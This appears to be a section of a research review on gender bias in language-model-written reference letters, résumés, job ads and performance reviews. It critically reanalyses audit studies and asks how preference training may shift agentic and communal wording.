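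Choosing between "led" and "supported" is more like other single-word choices than like formatting, which is easy to add to any answer. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) compared how two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 3B continued the same medical abstracts. One was the base model, and the other was the version Meta had trained as an assistant, partly with human preferences. The assistant version used "underscore" as a verb 125 times per million words, compared with 4 times for the base model.

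To test whether people like such words, the researchers asked participants to choose between pairs of abstracts of similar length and content. In the 4,039 choices left after excluding careless participants, people preferred the abstract with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the formula would turn this slight preference into odds 2.6 times as high for the abstract with more of these words.

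That is a large effect from a small preference, but it is much smaller than a 29-fold increase in one word. Preferences may not be the whole explanation. Meta's assistant version also went through other training, and participants slightly disliked the abstracts that contained "nuanced", the word with the largest increase. The study makes it plausible that labelers' tastes affect vocabulary, but it does not show how much of the change they cause.

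Later training also makes models more repetitive, and preference training can evidently turn a slight tendency into a nearly fixed one. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, asked the open model OLMo 3 for arbitrary choices, such as a random popular butterfly. One answer dominated for 17.8% of 4,442 questions with the base model, 35.8% after training on example answers, 46.2% after DPO, and 51.5% after a final stage that rewards answers a program can check.

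Most of the new habits were fragile. When Vo and colleagues put the same question in an everyday scenario, the dominant answer was usually no longer dominant. So a chatbot that nearly always writes "led" in response to one request for a reference might write something else when a manager words the request differently.

### Before-and-after studies of gender

*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) comes closest to the comparison needed for Anna's case. In this study, the same four stages of OLMo 3 wrote 19,200 short stories about people in 15 occupations. Half of the stories came from prompts that stated the person's gender, and half from prompts that left it open.

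When the prompt left gender open, the odds that the story was about a woman were 2.31 times the base model's after training on example answers, 2.77 times after DPO (95% range 1.65 to 4.65), and 3.14 times after the final stage. Most of the increase came before any preference training, and DPO may have added nothing, since its range includes 2.31. The base model received a different kind of prompt, which could account for part of the first increase.

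Carpenters remained mostly men in these stories and secretaries mostly women. Multiplying the odds that a character is a woman by the same factor in every occupation would have this result, because it adds women overall and keeps the occupations in the same order by share of women. But the statistical model assumes one multiplier for all occupations at each stage, so its estimates can't confirm that the change was uniform.

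When the prompt stated gender, training affected stories about men and women differently. Stories about men became more varied by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations, depending on the stage. Stories about women became more varied by 0.27 after the first stage, and the increase was not statistically significant after the later ones. Training also made the portrayals less favorable, but the drop was smaller for women. Gadhia and colleagues didn't measure agentic or communal wording. More uniform stories about women could mean that the model relies on a stereotype, or just that it repeats the same plot.

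Ovalle, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2024) show in *The Root Shapes the Fruit* how much the base model matters. They tested 16 models: four base models and three further-trained versions of each. The models continued sentences that stated a person's gender identity, and a classifier marked continuations that portrayed the person negatively. The researchers measured how much more often this happened to transgender and nonbinary people than to people described as men or women.

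| Base model | Before training | DPO only | Example answers, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 14.7 points | 10.9 | 14.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.3 points | 8.0 | 15.5 |
| Llama 7B | 7.0 points | 6.8 | 13.6 |
| Llama 13B | 3.9 points | 9.5 | 13.1 |

All the DPO versions learned from the same preference data, yet the gap shrank in some models and more than doubled in others, so a developer can't tell from the preference data alone whether a bias will grow or shrink. These figures are in percentage points, so some of the differences could come from different starting rates, as in the worked example. They also measure hostility toward a minority, which training may affect quite differently from praise for a nurse.

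Only one of these experiments trained a model directly on agentic and communal words. In *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models*, Mahesh (2025) tried to get a Llama chatbot to complete phrases like "The nurse was" with at least one agentic word, such as "confident", and at least one communal word, such as "caring". After DPO on 750 pairs that favored balanced sentences, only about 4.5% of the completions had both, compared with 99.9% after training the model to imitate 750 example sentences.

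Mahesh concludes that preference training can't teach a model to combine two requirements. The reweighting formula suggests a narrower explanation, because training multiplies the starting odds, and three chatbots that Mahesh tested without extra training almost never used both agentic and communal words in one sentence. If the trained model began at 0.5%, a tenfold increase in its odds would bring it only to 4.8%. The pairs also compared balanced sentences with unbalanced ones, which didn't train the model to avoid sentences with neither kind of word. Those sentences made up 66% of the results. The learning rate for DPO was a quarter of the rate for training on the example sentences, so the comparison between the two methods wasn't equal. Since none of the sentences was specifically about a man or a woman, the experiment can't show whether training would have changed Anna's sentence and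 Mark's by the same amount.

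## Audits of reference letters written by language models

Users see only the finished letter, not the training behind it, and several teams have tested such letters directly. Letters ChatGPT wrote in 2023 often used more communal language for women than for men, while the difference in agentic language depended on the prompt and on how researchers measured it. An audit of a 2025 version found neither difference, but it was too small to rule out a gap as large as the one in some letters written by people.

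### How a letter audit works

In a letter audit, researchers send a chatbot two requests that differ only in the person's name, pronouns or stated gender, then compare the letters. For example, one request might name Anna and the other Mark, with the same record. Using identical records is the main advantage over studies of letters written by people, where the men and women may have had different records.

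Chatbots choose words partly at random, so two identical requests for Anna's letter would produce different text. An audit therefore needs enough letters to separate a pattern from noise. *Gender and Racial Bias in AI-Generated Letters of Recommendation*, a 2026 conference abstract, reports that ChatGPT's letters differed with details as small as a last name, but some difference would appear even if the name stayed the same. In *Bias Perpetuates Bias*, three ChatGPT letters for a female surgeon referred more often to "compassion" and "empathy", and three for a male surgeon to "respect" and "skill", but six letters are too few to establish a gap.

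Researchers also decide how much to tell the model. If they give only a name, an age and an occupation, the model has to make up the rest, which exposes its associations with gender. Supplying a biography makes the test closer to how a manager would use the model. They then score the letters with word lists or a classifier.

### The first large audit

*Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, by Yixin Wan and colleagues, used both designs. The team tested ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5 at the time, and Alpaca, a small open model from Stanford.

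In the design without biographies, ChatGPT wrote 120 letters for Kelly or Joseph, covering five ages and 12 occupations. The researchers compared the letters using odds ratios:

odds ratio = odds that a word in Joseph's letters is on a list / odds that a word in Kelly's letters is on it

The ratio was 1.18 for agentic words, which were more common for Joseph, and 0.91 for communal words, which were more common for Kelly. Words about leadership (1.07) and ability (1.08) were slightly more common for Joseph, and words about personal life (0.84) were more common for Kelly. The team treated this as a preliminary check. With only one name per gender, the result could be due to associations with "Kelly" or "Joseph" other than gender.

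For the main test, the researchers took biographies from Wikipedia, gave each person a random new name, and made male and female versions. ChatGPT wrote 6,028 letters from these, half for men and half for women. Alpaca produced 4,228 usable letters. About 60% of the biographies were of actors, comedians or writers, so the letters may not resemble those for people in other jobs, such as nurses.

Classifiers then measured what share of each letter's sentences was formal, positive or agentic. The study reports the differences as t statistics, which grow with the number of letters. To see how large a difference is, divide out the sample size. For ChatGPT's agency result,

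d ≈ t × √(2/n) = 10.47 × √(2/3,014) ≈ 0.27

where n is the number of letters per gender and d is the difference in standard deviations. The table gives the same conversion for the other results, assuming that half of Alpaca's usable letters were for men.

| Measure (higher for men) | ChatGPT, t | ChatGPT, d | Alpaca, t | Alpaca, d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | 1.48 | 0.04 | 3.04 | 0.09 |
| Positivity | 5.93 | 0.15 | 1.47 | 0.05 |
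| Agency | 10.47 | 0.27 | 8.42 | 0.26 |

Agency had the largest gap for both models. A d of 0.27 means a randomly chosen letter for a man would be more agentic than one for a woman about 58% of the time. ChatGPT's formality result and Alpaca's positivity result pass only a lenient threshold (p below 0.10) and could easily be due to chance.

Wan and Chang later scored letters from this audit with their more accurate classifier. It labeled 57.5% of the sentences about men and 55.2% of those about women as agentic, a gap of 2.3 points, or about a third of a sentence in a 15-sentence letter.

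Some of ChatGPT's wording fits the stereotype. Given male and female versions of one biography, it described the man as "a standout in the industry" and the woman as "great to work with". But the researchers picked such examples by hand, and the full word rankings fit the stereotype less consistently. "Warm" and "emotional" were among the ten adjectives that leaned most toward women in ChatGPT's letters, but "kind", "humble" and "generous" were among the ten that leaned most toward men. "Trailblazer" was one of the nouns that leaned most toward women.

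### Details the model invented

If a manager gives a chatbot two lines about an employee and gets back a full-page reference letter, the chatbot has made up most of it. AI researchers call these invented parts hallucinations. Wan and colleagues suspected that stereotypes might be stronger in them, and use "hallucination bias" for cases where invented content repeats or exaggerates a model's bias.

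To find invented content, the researchers used a model that judges whether one text follows from another. They counted a sentence in the letter as invented if it didn't follow from the biography. They then tested whether the invented sentences were less agentic than the whole letter for women, and more agentic for men.

For both chatbots, invented sentences about women were less agentic than the full letters (p < 10⁻⁹). The researchers conclude that the models amplify bias when they invent content.

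The results for men, with a p-value of 1.00 for both chatbots, undermine that conclusion. In a one-sided test, a p-value that close to 1 means the data strongly favor the opposite direction, so the invented sentences about men were also less agentic than the full letters. The formality and positivity results have the same problem, because there too the invented sentences differed from the full letters in the same direction for both genders.

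There is an innocent explanation. The facts in a biography are mostly career achievements, which tend to sound agentic. The sentences that don't follow from it include general praise, such as calling someone a joy to work with, which no biography would contain. Amplification requires a different comparison:

amplification = agency gap in invented sentences − agency gap in whole letters

Suppose whole letters are 57% agentic for men and 55% for women, and invented sentences are 50% and 45% agentic. The gender gap grows from 2 points to 5, so the amplification is 3 points. If the invented sentences were 50% and 48% agentic, the gap would stay at 2 points and there would be no amplification, although the invented sentences would still be less agentic than the whole letters for both genders. The published tests can't distinguish these two cases.

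### A benchmark for gender and race

Wan and Chang turned the design without biographies into a benchmark of 5,400 prompts: 2,400 for reference letters, 2,400 for short biographies and 600 for reviews of professors. Each prompt states a person's name, race and gender. They ran the benchmark on GPT-3.5, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B and scored the generated text with their classifier.

Their own measure subtracts the communal share of sentences from the agentic share. Every sentence gets one label or the other, so this doubles the difference between men and women. Each cell of the table instead gives the percentage of agentic sentences for men and for women, with the simpler agency gap in parentheses, in percentage points.

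| Text | Comparison texts | ChatGPT | Mistral | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 57.5 / 55.2 (2.3) | 57.9 / 53.3 (4.7) | 53.1 / 47.7 (5.4) | 60.2 / 55.5 (4.7) |
| Biographies | 68.9 / 63.8 (5.1) | 42.5 / 38.3 (4.2) | 57.9 / 52.5 (5.4) | 56.3 / 52.0 (4.3) |
| Professor reviews | 78.8 / 77.8 (0.9) | 36.1 / 32.8 (3.3) | 43.6 / 39.5 (4.1) | 41.4 / 35.7 (5.8) |

ChatGPT, Mistral and Llama 3 all wrote more agentically about men than about women in all three kinds of text. Wan and Chang call Llama 3 the most biased overall, but in reference letters its gender gap was about the same as ChatGPT's and smaller than Mistral's.

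Letters for Black people were less agentic than letters for White people, by about 3 points for ChatGPT and Mistral and 6 points for Llama 3. Llama 3's racial gap was larger than its gender gap.

Wan and Chang emphasize the combination of race and gender. In ChatGPT's letters, 59.9% of sentences were agentic for White men, 55.1% for White women, 56.7% for Black men and 52.3% for Black women. If the gender difference among White people and the racial difference among men simply added up, the figure for Black women would be

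59.9 − 4.8 − 3.2 = 51.9%

The actual figure is almost the same. Llama 3's letters also follow this pattern, with an actual figure of 52.7% for Black women and a predicted figure of 51.9%. Black women had the least agentic letters from both models because they faced both the racial and gender differences, with no sign of an extra penalty for the combination. Mistral's least agentic letters were for Hispanic women.

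These prompts state race and gender outright, for example by describing someone as a "Black female" student. Few managers would write that in a request, and it may affect the letter more than a name alone would.

### Are the models more biased than people?

Wan and Chang conclude that language models show more gender bias than human writers do. They base this on the "comparison texts" in the table, some of which suit the purpose much better than others.

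Wan and Chang found no large public collection of letters written by people, so the first row of the table compares model-written letters with those that models had written for *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*. Giving a model more facts seems to help. Letters that started from a biography had a gap of 2.3 points, about half the gap in letters that started from a bare description. The prompts and models also differed, so this isn't a clean test, but a manager who describes Anna's work in detail probably leaves less room for stereotypes.

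The biographies do come from people, and the claim mostly fails for them. ChatGPT and Llama 3 had smaller gender gaps than the human writers, and Mistral's was only slightly larger. In log-odds, which adjust for the different starting levels, the human gap (0.23) was the largest of the four. The human biographies also describe real people. Among nurses, 50.3% of sentences about men and 46.6% of those about women were agentic, and some of that difference may reflect differences in the jobs they had held.

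Professor reviews are the only human-written texts with a clearly smaller gap than the models'. They come from a website where students rate their teachers, and the sample has 2,069 reviews of men and 447 of women. The gap ranges from 22 points in favor of men in accounting to 10 points in favor of women in fine arts, so the average of 0.9 is not very reliable. The classifier also labeled about 78% of the students' sentences agentic, compared with 33% to 44% of the models'.

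A fairer comparison gives people and a model the same facts. *Contaminated Collaboration* did this with career plans for fictional graduates. The people were more biased, with an agency gap of 11.7 points for students who wrote without AI, compared with the 1.9-point gap described earlier for Llama 3.3 70B with a neutral prompt. But only 40 students wrote without AI, so their true gap could be anywhere from about 0 to 23 points, and the neutral prompt told the model to rely on each graduate's experience and skills. None of these studies compared people and models on equal terms for reference letters.

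### Two hundred names and six prompts

*What's in a Name?* (Kaplan et al., 2024), an experiment in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, used the 100 most popular male and 100 most popular female names in the United States over the past century to avoid relying on one or two names. Research assistants typed each request into ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) by hand in a fresh browser session, to match the way people really use it. The team collected 1,400 letters in mid-2023.

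The requests contained no facts about the person, only a name and a purpose. There were three short prompts and three longer ones. The researchers counted words with LIWC, using 22 of its standard measures and six new lists based on earlier research into biased letters. These are the results for the agentic and communal lists:

| Purpose of the letter | Agentic words | Communal words |
|---|---|---|
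| A research position | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| An early career award | More for men | No clear difference |
| A kind colleague award | More for men | More for women |
| A research position in Colorado | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| An achievement award for biological scientists | More for women | More for women |
| An award for a hardworking, compassionate colleague | More for women | More for women |

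Whenever the frequency of communal words differed by gender, letters for women contained more of them. The gender difference in agentic words reversed between the short award prompts and the long ones. The long prompts also differed in content, so it isn't clear whether length or content caused the reversal.

This seems to conflict with the large agency gap in the earlier audit of the same chatbot. Part of the explanation may be the classifier, which puts agentic and communal language at opposite ends of a single scale. If Mark's letter has six agentic and four communal sentences, and Anna's has six of each, the classifier scores Mark's letter as 60% agentic and Anna's as 50%. Extra communal sentences about women can therefore produce an "agency gap" on their own. Kaplan and colleagues used word lists, which count agentic and communal words separately, and found that the communal difference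 was more consistent than the agentic one.

The strongest and most consistent result was for "clout", a LIWC score meant to capture a confident, high-status style. Letters for women scored higher on five of the six prompts. Kaplan and colleagues interpret this as a paternalistic tone, in which the writer speaks with authority about someone of lower status. But the score could also be higher without any difference in tone, because the clout formula adds points for words about other people, and the letters for women usually had more of those.

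The team also had ChatGPT write 100 letters each for "Mary" and "James", using the early career award prompt. That prompt had produced fewer agentic words for women when the team used 200 names, but Mary's letters had more agentic words than James's, and more communal ones. Two audits that each used a single pair of names could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same chatbot and prompt.

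### Later audits and a newer model

Not every early audit found a gap. *Gender Bias in Artificial Intelligence-Written Letters of Reference* (2024) tested letters that ChatGPT wrote for otherwise identical men and women applying to train as ear, nose and throat surgeons. A gender-bias calculator gave the letters an average male lean of 39.15% for women and 37.85% for men, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.77). Every letter leaned toward male-associated words, and the applicant's school, research and other activities affected the score more clearly than gender did.

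In *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation*, Mao, Glenn and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model, ChatGPT-5.0, in October 2025. They wrote 30 requests for letters to orthopedic surgery programs, each describing a different relationship between the writer and the applicant. The applicant was "Hannah" in one version and "Eric" in the other. They used the agentic and communal word lists from Kaplan and colleagues.

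The differences on those lists had almost vanished. Agentic words made up 2.15% of Eric's letters and 2.11% of Hannah's (p = 0.76), and communal words made up 0.88% and 0.86% (p = 0.86). Hannah's letters still had more auxiliary verbs, personal pronouns and words about communication. When the team repeated the test with the name "Alex" and changed only the pronouns, those three differences disappeared, but the women's letters had more "prosocial" words.

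Chance is a simpler explanation for these differences, which Mao and colleagues describe as subtle but systematic. Leaving out the two measures that only count gendered words, each round had 30 comparisons, so one or two would be expected to look significant by chance. Three did in one round and one did in the other. None was significant in both rounds, and none would remain significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

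Mao and colleagues found no agentic or communal gap, but they could have missed a small one, since they say they could reliably detect only medium or larger effects. Their p-value for agentic words implies a 95% range from about 0.23 percentage points more for Hannah to 0.31 points more for Eric. In a 300-word letter, the upper end is roughly one extra agentic word for Eric. The gap of about 0.1 points that Madera and colleagues found in human letters falls well within that range, though their word lists were different.

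It is therefore unclear whether the early findings still hold. ChatGPT may have improved between 2023 and 2025, but the prompts changed too, and Mao and colleagues didn't run theirs on the older model. Their prompts included more information than a name and an award, which may reduce the gap regardless of the model. Consistent with their findings, *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) reports no broad gender difference in agentic or communal words for German résumés. To learn whether newer models are less biased, researchers could repeat the 200-name experiment with its original prompts.

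### What finished letters reveal about reward models

None of these audits shows where a gap came from. Under the idealized formula for reward training, a gender-dependent preference adds to whatever log-odds gap was there before, and an audit measures only the total. In Wan and Chang's benchmark, ChatGPT's letters had a gap of 0.19 in log-odds. At least three histories would lead to it:

- The gap was already 0.19, and the reward model treated men and women alike.
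- There was no gap at first, and a gender-dependent reward preference added 0.19.
- The gap was 0.50, and the reward model removed 0.31 of it.

Anna would get the same letter in all three histories, even though the reward model doesn't affect the gap in the first, causes it in the second and helps in the third.

Stanford researchers trained Alpaca to imitate example answers, without using a reward model, yet its agency gap was about as large as ChatGPT's (0.26 and 0.27 standard deviations). A chatbot can evidently have such a gap without any reward training of its own. This is only weak evidence about the role of reward training, because the example answers came from an OpenAI model that had been through it, and Alpaca could have learned the gap from those answers.

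Instructions are another possible cause, as *Contaminated Collaboration* showed with a gender-biased prompt. Companies give their chatbots instructions that users don't see, so an audit through the ChatGPT website measures the combined effect of those instructions and the model's training.

The overall level of agentic language is no better as evidence of reward models' influence. Llama 3 wrote the most agentic letters in the benchmark, and Christian and colleagues found that Llama-based reward models rank agentic words higher than Gemma-based ones do. But the benchmark didn't include Gemma, and Mistral's biographies and professor reviews were more agentic than Llama 3's. The male-leaning letters for surgeons are just as ambiguous, because either a uniform reward preference for agentic words or the ordinary habit of filling references with achievements could produce them.

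Researchers could narrow down the cause by running the same letter prompts on every training stage of an open model, as Gadhia and colleagues did for short stories with OLMo 3. If the log-odds gap changed between the version trained on example answers and the version trained on preferences, preference training would be the likely cause. The base model is harder to include because it would need a different kind of prompt, such as the opening line of a letter about Anna, and the results above show how much changing the prompt can matter.

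## Résumés, job ads and performance reviews written by language models

People also use chatbots to write their own résumés, and some employers then use a language model to sort the applications. *Automating inequality?*, a Bocconi University study published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026, tested both steps. The models put more communal language in women's résumés. When models scored the résumés, women lost points in male-dominated jobs and gained points in female-dominated ones. There is much less evidence about job ads and performance reviews.

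### Which words gave the gender away

The Bocconi team had six models write 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations in the US labor market, 60 per model in each occupation. The models were OpenAI's GPT 5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Grok 4.1, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek 3.2. The researchers assigned the applicant's gender at random in the prompts and kept everything else the same, so a consistent difference between men's and women's résumés must come from the models. Elass had registered the project's plan two years earlier in *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (2024), with three versions of each request: one for a woman, one for a man and one that left gender out.

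Women's résumés more often stressed friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra duties, according to a Russian news report on the study, *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* (Antipov, 2026). The first two are clearly communal, and the third fits Madera and colleagues' definition of communal behavior fairly well. Antipov adds that such duties rarely help anyone get promoted. He does not report a matching shortage of agentic words in women's résumés, so the result resembles the 200-name letter experiment, where the communal difference was more consistent than the agentic one.

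The researchers then removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, and trained a classifier to predict from the remaining text whether a language model had written the résumé for a man or a woman. It was right 81% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing if half the résumés were for women.

That is a much stronger signal than a gap in agentic language alone would give. If a score follows a bell curve in both groups, the best possible accuracy from that score is Φ(d/2), where d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations and Φ converts it to a probability. ChatGPT's 2023 letters had an agency gap of 0.27 standard deviations, which gives an accuracy of only 55%. To reach 81%, d has to be about 1.8. A classifier could get there by combining many weak clues, since independent clues add up as

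combined d = √(d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + …)

Reaching 81% would take about 42 clues of 0.27 each, or a few strong ones, such as a type of degree or a previous job that a model gives mostly to women. The 81% therefore shows that the résumés differed a lot by gender, but not that agentic and communal words account for most of the difference.

The figure also doesn't measure how well an employer could identify a real applicant's gender from an ordinary résumé, as Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) points out.

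### When models score the résumés

In the second stage, models rated how suitable each candidate was for the job. Averaged over all occupations, men and women scored almost the same. In occupations where women hold no more than 10% of the jobs, women scored about 2.7% lower than men. Where women hold more than 80% of the jobs, they scored higher by about the same amount.

If nursing follows this pattern, Anna would have a small advantage over Mark when both apply for nursing jobs. Mark would have the advantage if both retrained as electricians. An audit that pooled the two occupations would find no bias, even though the models treated Anna and Mark differently in both. Carlos Carrasco Farré, a professor of AI at Toulouse Business School, says in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) that this cancellation helps explain why earlier studies contradicted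 each other.

In a December 2024 seminar abstract on this project, Elass, Gauthier and colleagues (2024) reported that language models discriminated against women, most of all in male-dominated or highly unequal occupations, and that the bias grew when models both wrote and screened the applications. In the published study, women still face a penalty in male-dominated jobs but have an equal advantage elsewhere. The newer models may behave differently from those of 2024.

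Other screening experiments had mixed results. Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) found a similar job-by-job pattern with Mexican CVs. But in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026), models choosing between paired CVs favored candidates with female names.

A 2.7% difference in scores sounds negligible, but it matters near a cutoff. The Bocconi team simulated a first round of hiring and found that in occupations with less than 10% women, women were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to get through. The figure is a difference in probability, not in odds. How serious it is depends on how many applicants pass, as these hypothetical pass rates show:

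| Men who pass | Women who pass | Fewer women passing than men | Reduction in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45.2% | 10% | 18% |
| 20% | 15.2% | 24% | 28% |
| 10% | 5.2% | 48% | 51% |

The score gap behind such a result can be small. If scores follow a bell curve and about half of all applicants pass, a gap of 0.12 standard deviations is enough to produce a difference of 4.8 percentage points between men's and women's pass rates. If about a fifth pass, the same difference requires a gap of 0.17 standard deviations.

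### The label and the wording

A screening model could give a woman a lower score because her résumé states her gender or because the rest of the text differs from that of men's résumés. The researchers separated the two effects by changing only the stated gender on the same document, and found that both affected the score.

These invented scores for a male-dominated job show how the separation works:

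| Résumé text | Labeled as a woman's | Labeled as a man's |
|---|---|---|
| Written for a woman | 75.9 | 76.8 |
| Written for a man | 77.1 | 78.0 |

The full gap, from the top left to the bottom right, is 2.1 points, or 2.7% of the man's score. Changing only the label accounts for 0.9 points, and changing only the text accounts for 1.2.

An employer who hides applicants' names and gender would remove at most the 0.9 points, and perhaps less, because a screening model may infer gender from the text, as the researchers' classifier did.

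A reward preference for agentic or communal language could change only the effect of the text, but that effect comes from the whole text. A model that invents a résumé for a woman may call her friendly and also give her different tasks or previous employers. To learn whether "friendly" helps or hurts her, researchers would have to change that word and leave her work history alone.

Whether the word helps may also depend on the job. Communal language might count as a qualification in a nurse's application but seem irrelevant in an electrician's. That would be consistent with the gap reversing between occupations, but so would a screening model that associates nursing with women regardless of an application's wording.

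### Recommended pay

The models also suggested a salary for each applicant. When the prompt stated the applicant's gender, they recommended 1.6% less for women on average. On a monthly salary of $5,000, this is about $79, or roughly $950 a year. In occupations where men's and women's actual pay differs most, the gap could reach about $186 a month. Carrasco Farré notes that the average gap in the models' recommendations is far smaller than the real pay gap.

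Gender differences in the salary recommendations, unlike those in the screening scores, didn't average out across occupations. Anna might therefore score well for a nursing job but still get a lower salary suggestion than Mark. Antipov reports that the researchers worry an applicant could take the suggested figure for an objective valuation and ask for less in an interview.

The researchers repeated the test with male and female names in place of a stated gender. In occupations with large pay gaps, five of the six models still recommended less for women, but GPT 5.4 recommended more. Names are more realistic than a stated gender, so the difference matters for predicting how a particular hiring tool will behave.

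### What instructions and extra detail changed

Asking the models to be gender-neutral did almost nothing, but asking them to favor women raised women's scores by more than 20%, whatever the occupation. That increase is over seven times the 2.7% penalty, and it would also help women in jobs where they already had an advantage. Carrasco Farré told SMC España that many companies rely on instructions like these to correct bias.

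Giving the models more detail about the applicant's education and experience worked better at the writing stage. It made the résumés for men and women more alike, as starting from a biography did for letters, probably because the models had less to invent. But it didn't remove the bias in scoring. If Anna gives the chatbot her full work history, she may get a résumé much like Mark's and still receive a different score.

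All of these experiments were in English and used the US labor market as their reference. Nobody applied for a real job, so the 4.8 points describe how models behaved in a simulation, not how many women employers have turned away.

### Younger women, older men

Models can also give women less experience in résumés without using communal language. In a study published in *Nature* in October 2025, Guilbeault and colleagues had ChatGPT write more than 34,500 résumés from prompts that used names such as Allison Baker and Matthew Owens. ChatGPT made the women 1.6 years younger than the men on average, according to Science News' *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger*. ChatGPT then rated the women as less qualified.

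Stanford University (2025) reports that the résumés ChatGPT wrote for women showed less experience than those it wrote for men, although it started from the same information for both, and that older men got higher ratings.

The résumés were one part of a larger study of how media portray age. The study analyzed 1.4 million images and videos and nine language models, covering 3,495 occupational and social categories, Walsh writes in a University of California article. Women consistently appeared younger than men, and the difference was largest in high-status, high-earning occupations.

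The danger is smaller for a real applicant. Anna can give a chatbot her age and the date she started work, so it doesn't need to invent them. The result matters more for interpreting résumé audits. Two résumés with the same shares of agentic and communal words could still differ by a year and a half of experience, and a word list would miss this difference even though an employer would notice it. Age and experience may also have helped the Bocconi classifier recognize women's résumés.

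It is harder to say how far ChatGPT's low ratings for women conflict with the near-zero average in the Bocconi study, because the two studies used different models and indicated gender differently. The *Nature* study also let ages vary, and a model that rates older men higher will rate women lower if it has assigned them younger ages.

Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in Generative AI-assisted Recruitment Processes*, studied a step before the résumé, when a graduate asks what jobs to apply for. They gave GPT-5 descriptions of Italian graduates under 35 and examined which occupations it suggested for men and women and which adjectives it used to describe them. With 24 profiles, the study can detect only very large differences. Suppose half the profiles were women's, and GPT-5 called 8 of the 12 women "empathetic" but only 4 of the 12 men. A difference at least that large,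 in either direction, would occur by chance about 22% of the time.

### Whose gender the model is responding to

In a reference letter, the manager who asks the chatbot and the employee it describes are different people. In a résumé they are usually the same person, and a job ad describes nobody in particular. So gender can reach the text by three routes, and not every document is open to all of them:

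| Document | Gender of the person described | Gender cues from the person asking | Gender typing of the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Résumé | The applicant's | Usually the applicant's too | The job applied for |
| Reference letter or performance review | The employee's | The manager's | The employee's job |
| Job ad | None | The recruiter's | The advertised job |

The letter and résumé audits mostly test the first route by changing a name or a stated gender. Armstrong, Liu and colleagues (2024) audited how GPT-3.5 scores and writes résumés. They used 32 names, four for each combination of gender and race, so that no single name could determine the result.

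The second route depends on how the user writes. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University reported in 2026 that prompts written in language associated with women got less formal and less complex replies. A name-swap test can't detect this, because the researcher writes both requests in the same style. If Anna and Mark each ask for help with a résumé in their own words, hers could come back plainer than his even if neither mentions gender. Less formal prose isn't necessarily communal, though, and a user can ask for a more formal draft.

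A reward model could contribute to this second route because it scores a response together with its prompt. Demir and colleagues changed only the gender mentioned in the prompt, so it is still a guess that the style of a request affects rewards in a similar way.

The Bocconi study shows why the third route needs its own test. In its screening stage, the direction of the gender gap depended on who usually does the job. An audit of letters or résumés for nurses alone could find the opposite gap from one for electricians. Researchers need to vary the person's gender within each job and then compare jobs. If they let the model choose a different job for each person, they can't tell whether "supportive" appears because the person is a woman or because the model made her a nurse.

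Further training of a base model may strengthen the role of gender in hiring decisions. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) conclude this from 29 models and 177 occupations in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*. The Bocconi résumés can't show whether reward training had the same effect on their wording, because the six models are finished products whose developers used many kinds of training.

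### Job ads

A reward model can affect ads for men's and women's jobs differently, because those ads tend to start from different wording. It can't reward agentic words more when they describe men, because a model writing a job ad has no applicant to describe.

Suppose a writing model begins with the shares of masculine, largely agentic words that Gaucher and colleagues counted in Canadian job ads, and a uniform reward preference triples the odds of each such word:

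- For male-dominated jobs, 0.97% becomes 2.85%.
- For female-dominated jobs, 0.70% becomes 2.07%.

The gap nearly triples, from 0.27 to 0.78 percentage points. In the earlier example with letters, tripling the odds narrowed the gap because about half of the sentences were already agentic. Single words are so rare that tripling their odds nearly triples both their frequency and the gap. Researchers could therefore conclude that a uniform preference widened a gap if they count words, but narrowed it if they classify sentences in the same text.

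Even 2.85% is only about a third of the 8.4% in the masculine ads that Gaucher and colleagues used in their experiments. Castilla and Rho found that a posting's wording had no practical effect on whether women applied, so a moderate change in one ad probably matters little. A widely used writing model could have a broader effect by changing thousands of ads, which is closer to the cumulative effect that Gaucher and colleagues describe.

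An audit of model-written job ads should keep the duties and requirements the same in each version and change only the job's association with men or women. This is difficult because the association comes from the duties themselves. An ad for a plumber, for example, will always differ in content from an ad for a nurse. One way to do it is to use jobs that men and women do in similar numbers, and tell the model in one version that the current team is mostly men and in the other that it is mostly women.

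### Performance reviews

The closest evidence on performance reviews in the letter audits comes from Wan and Chang's benchmark, where the share of agentic sentences in reviews of professors was 3 to 6 percentage points higher for men. The models had to make up these reviews from little more than a person's name, race and gender. A manager writing a real review has a year of the employee's work to draw on and may have to fill in a set form.

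The Bocconi results suggest that this should help, since specific information made the résumés for men and women more alike and may do the same for reviews. How much it helps depends largely on what the manager types. The model has to invent nearly everything if the manager types "Anna had a good year, please write two paragraphs", but very little if the prompt is "Anna ran the records switch on time and trained 14 colleagues".

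Praise for extra duties is a particular risk in a performance review. Suppose the model praises Anna for always being ready to help and Mark for finishing projects. Both reviews are positive, so a test that measured only tone would find no difference. But if the employer promotes people for finished projects, Mark's review is more useful to him. An audit should therefore record which accomplishments the model mentions, as well as how many agentic and communal words it uses.

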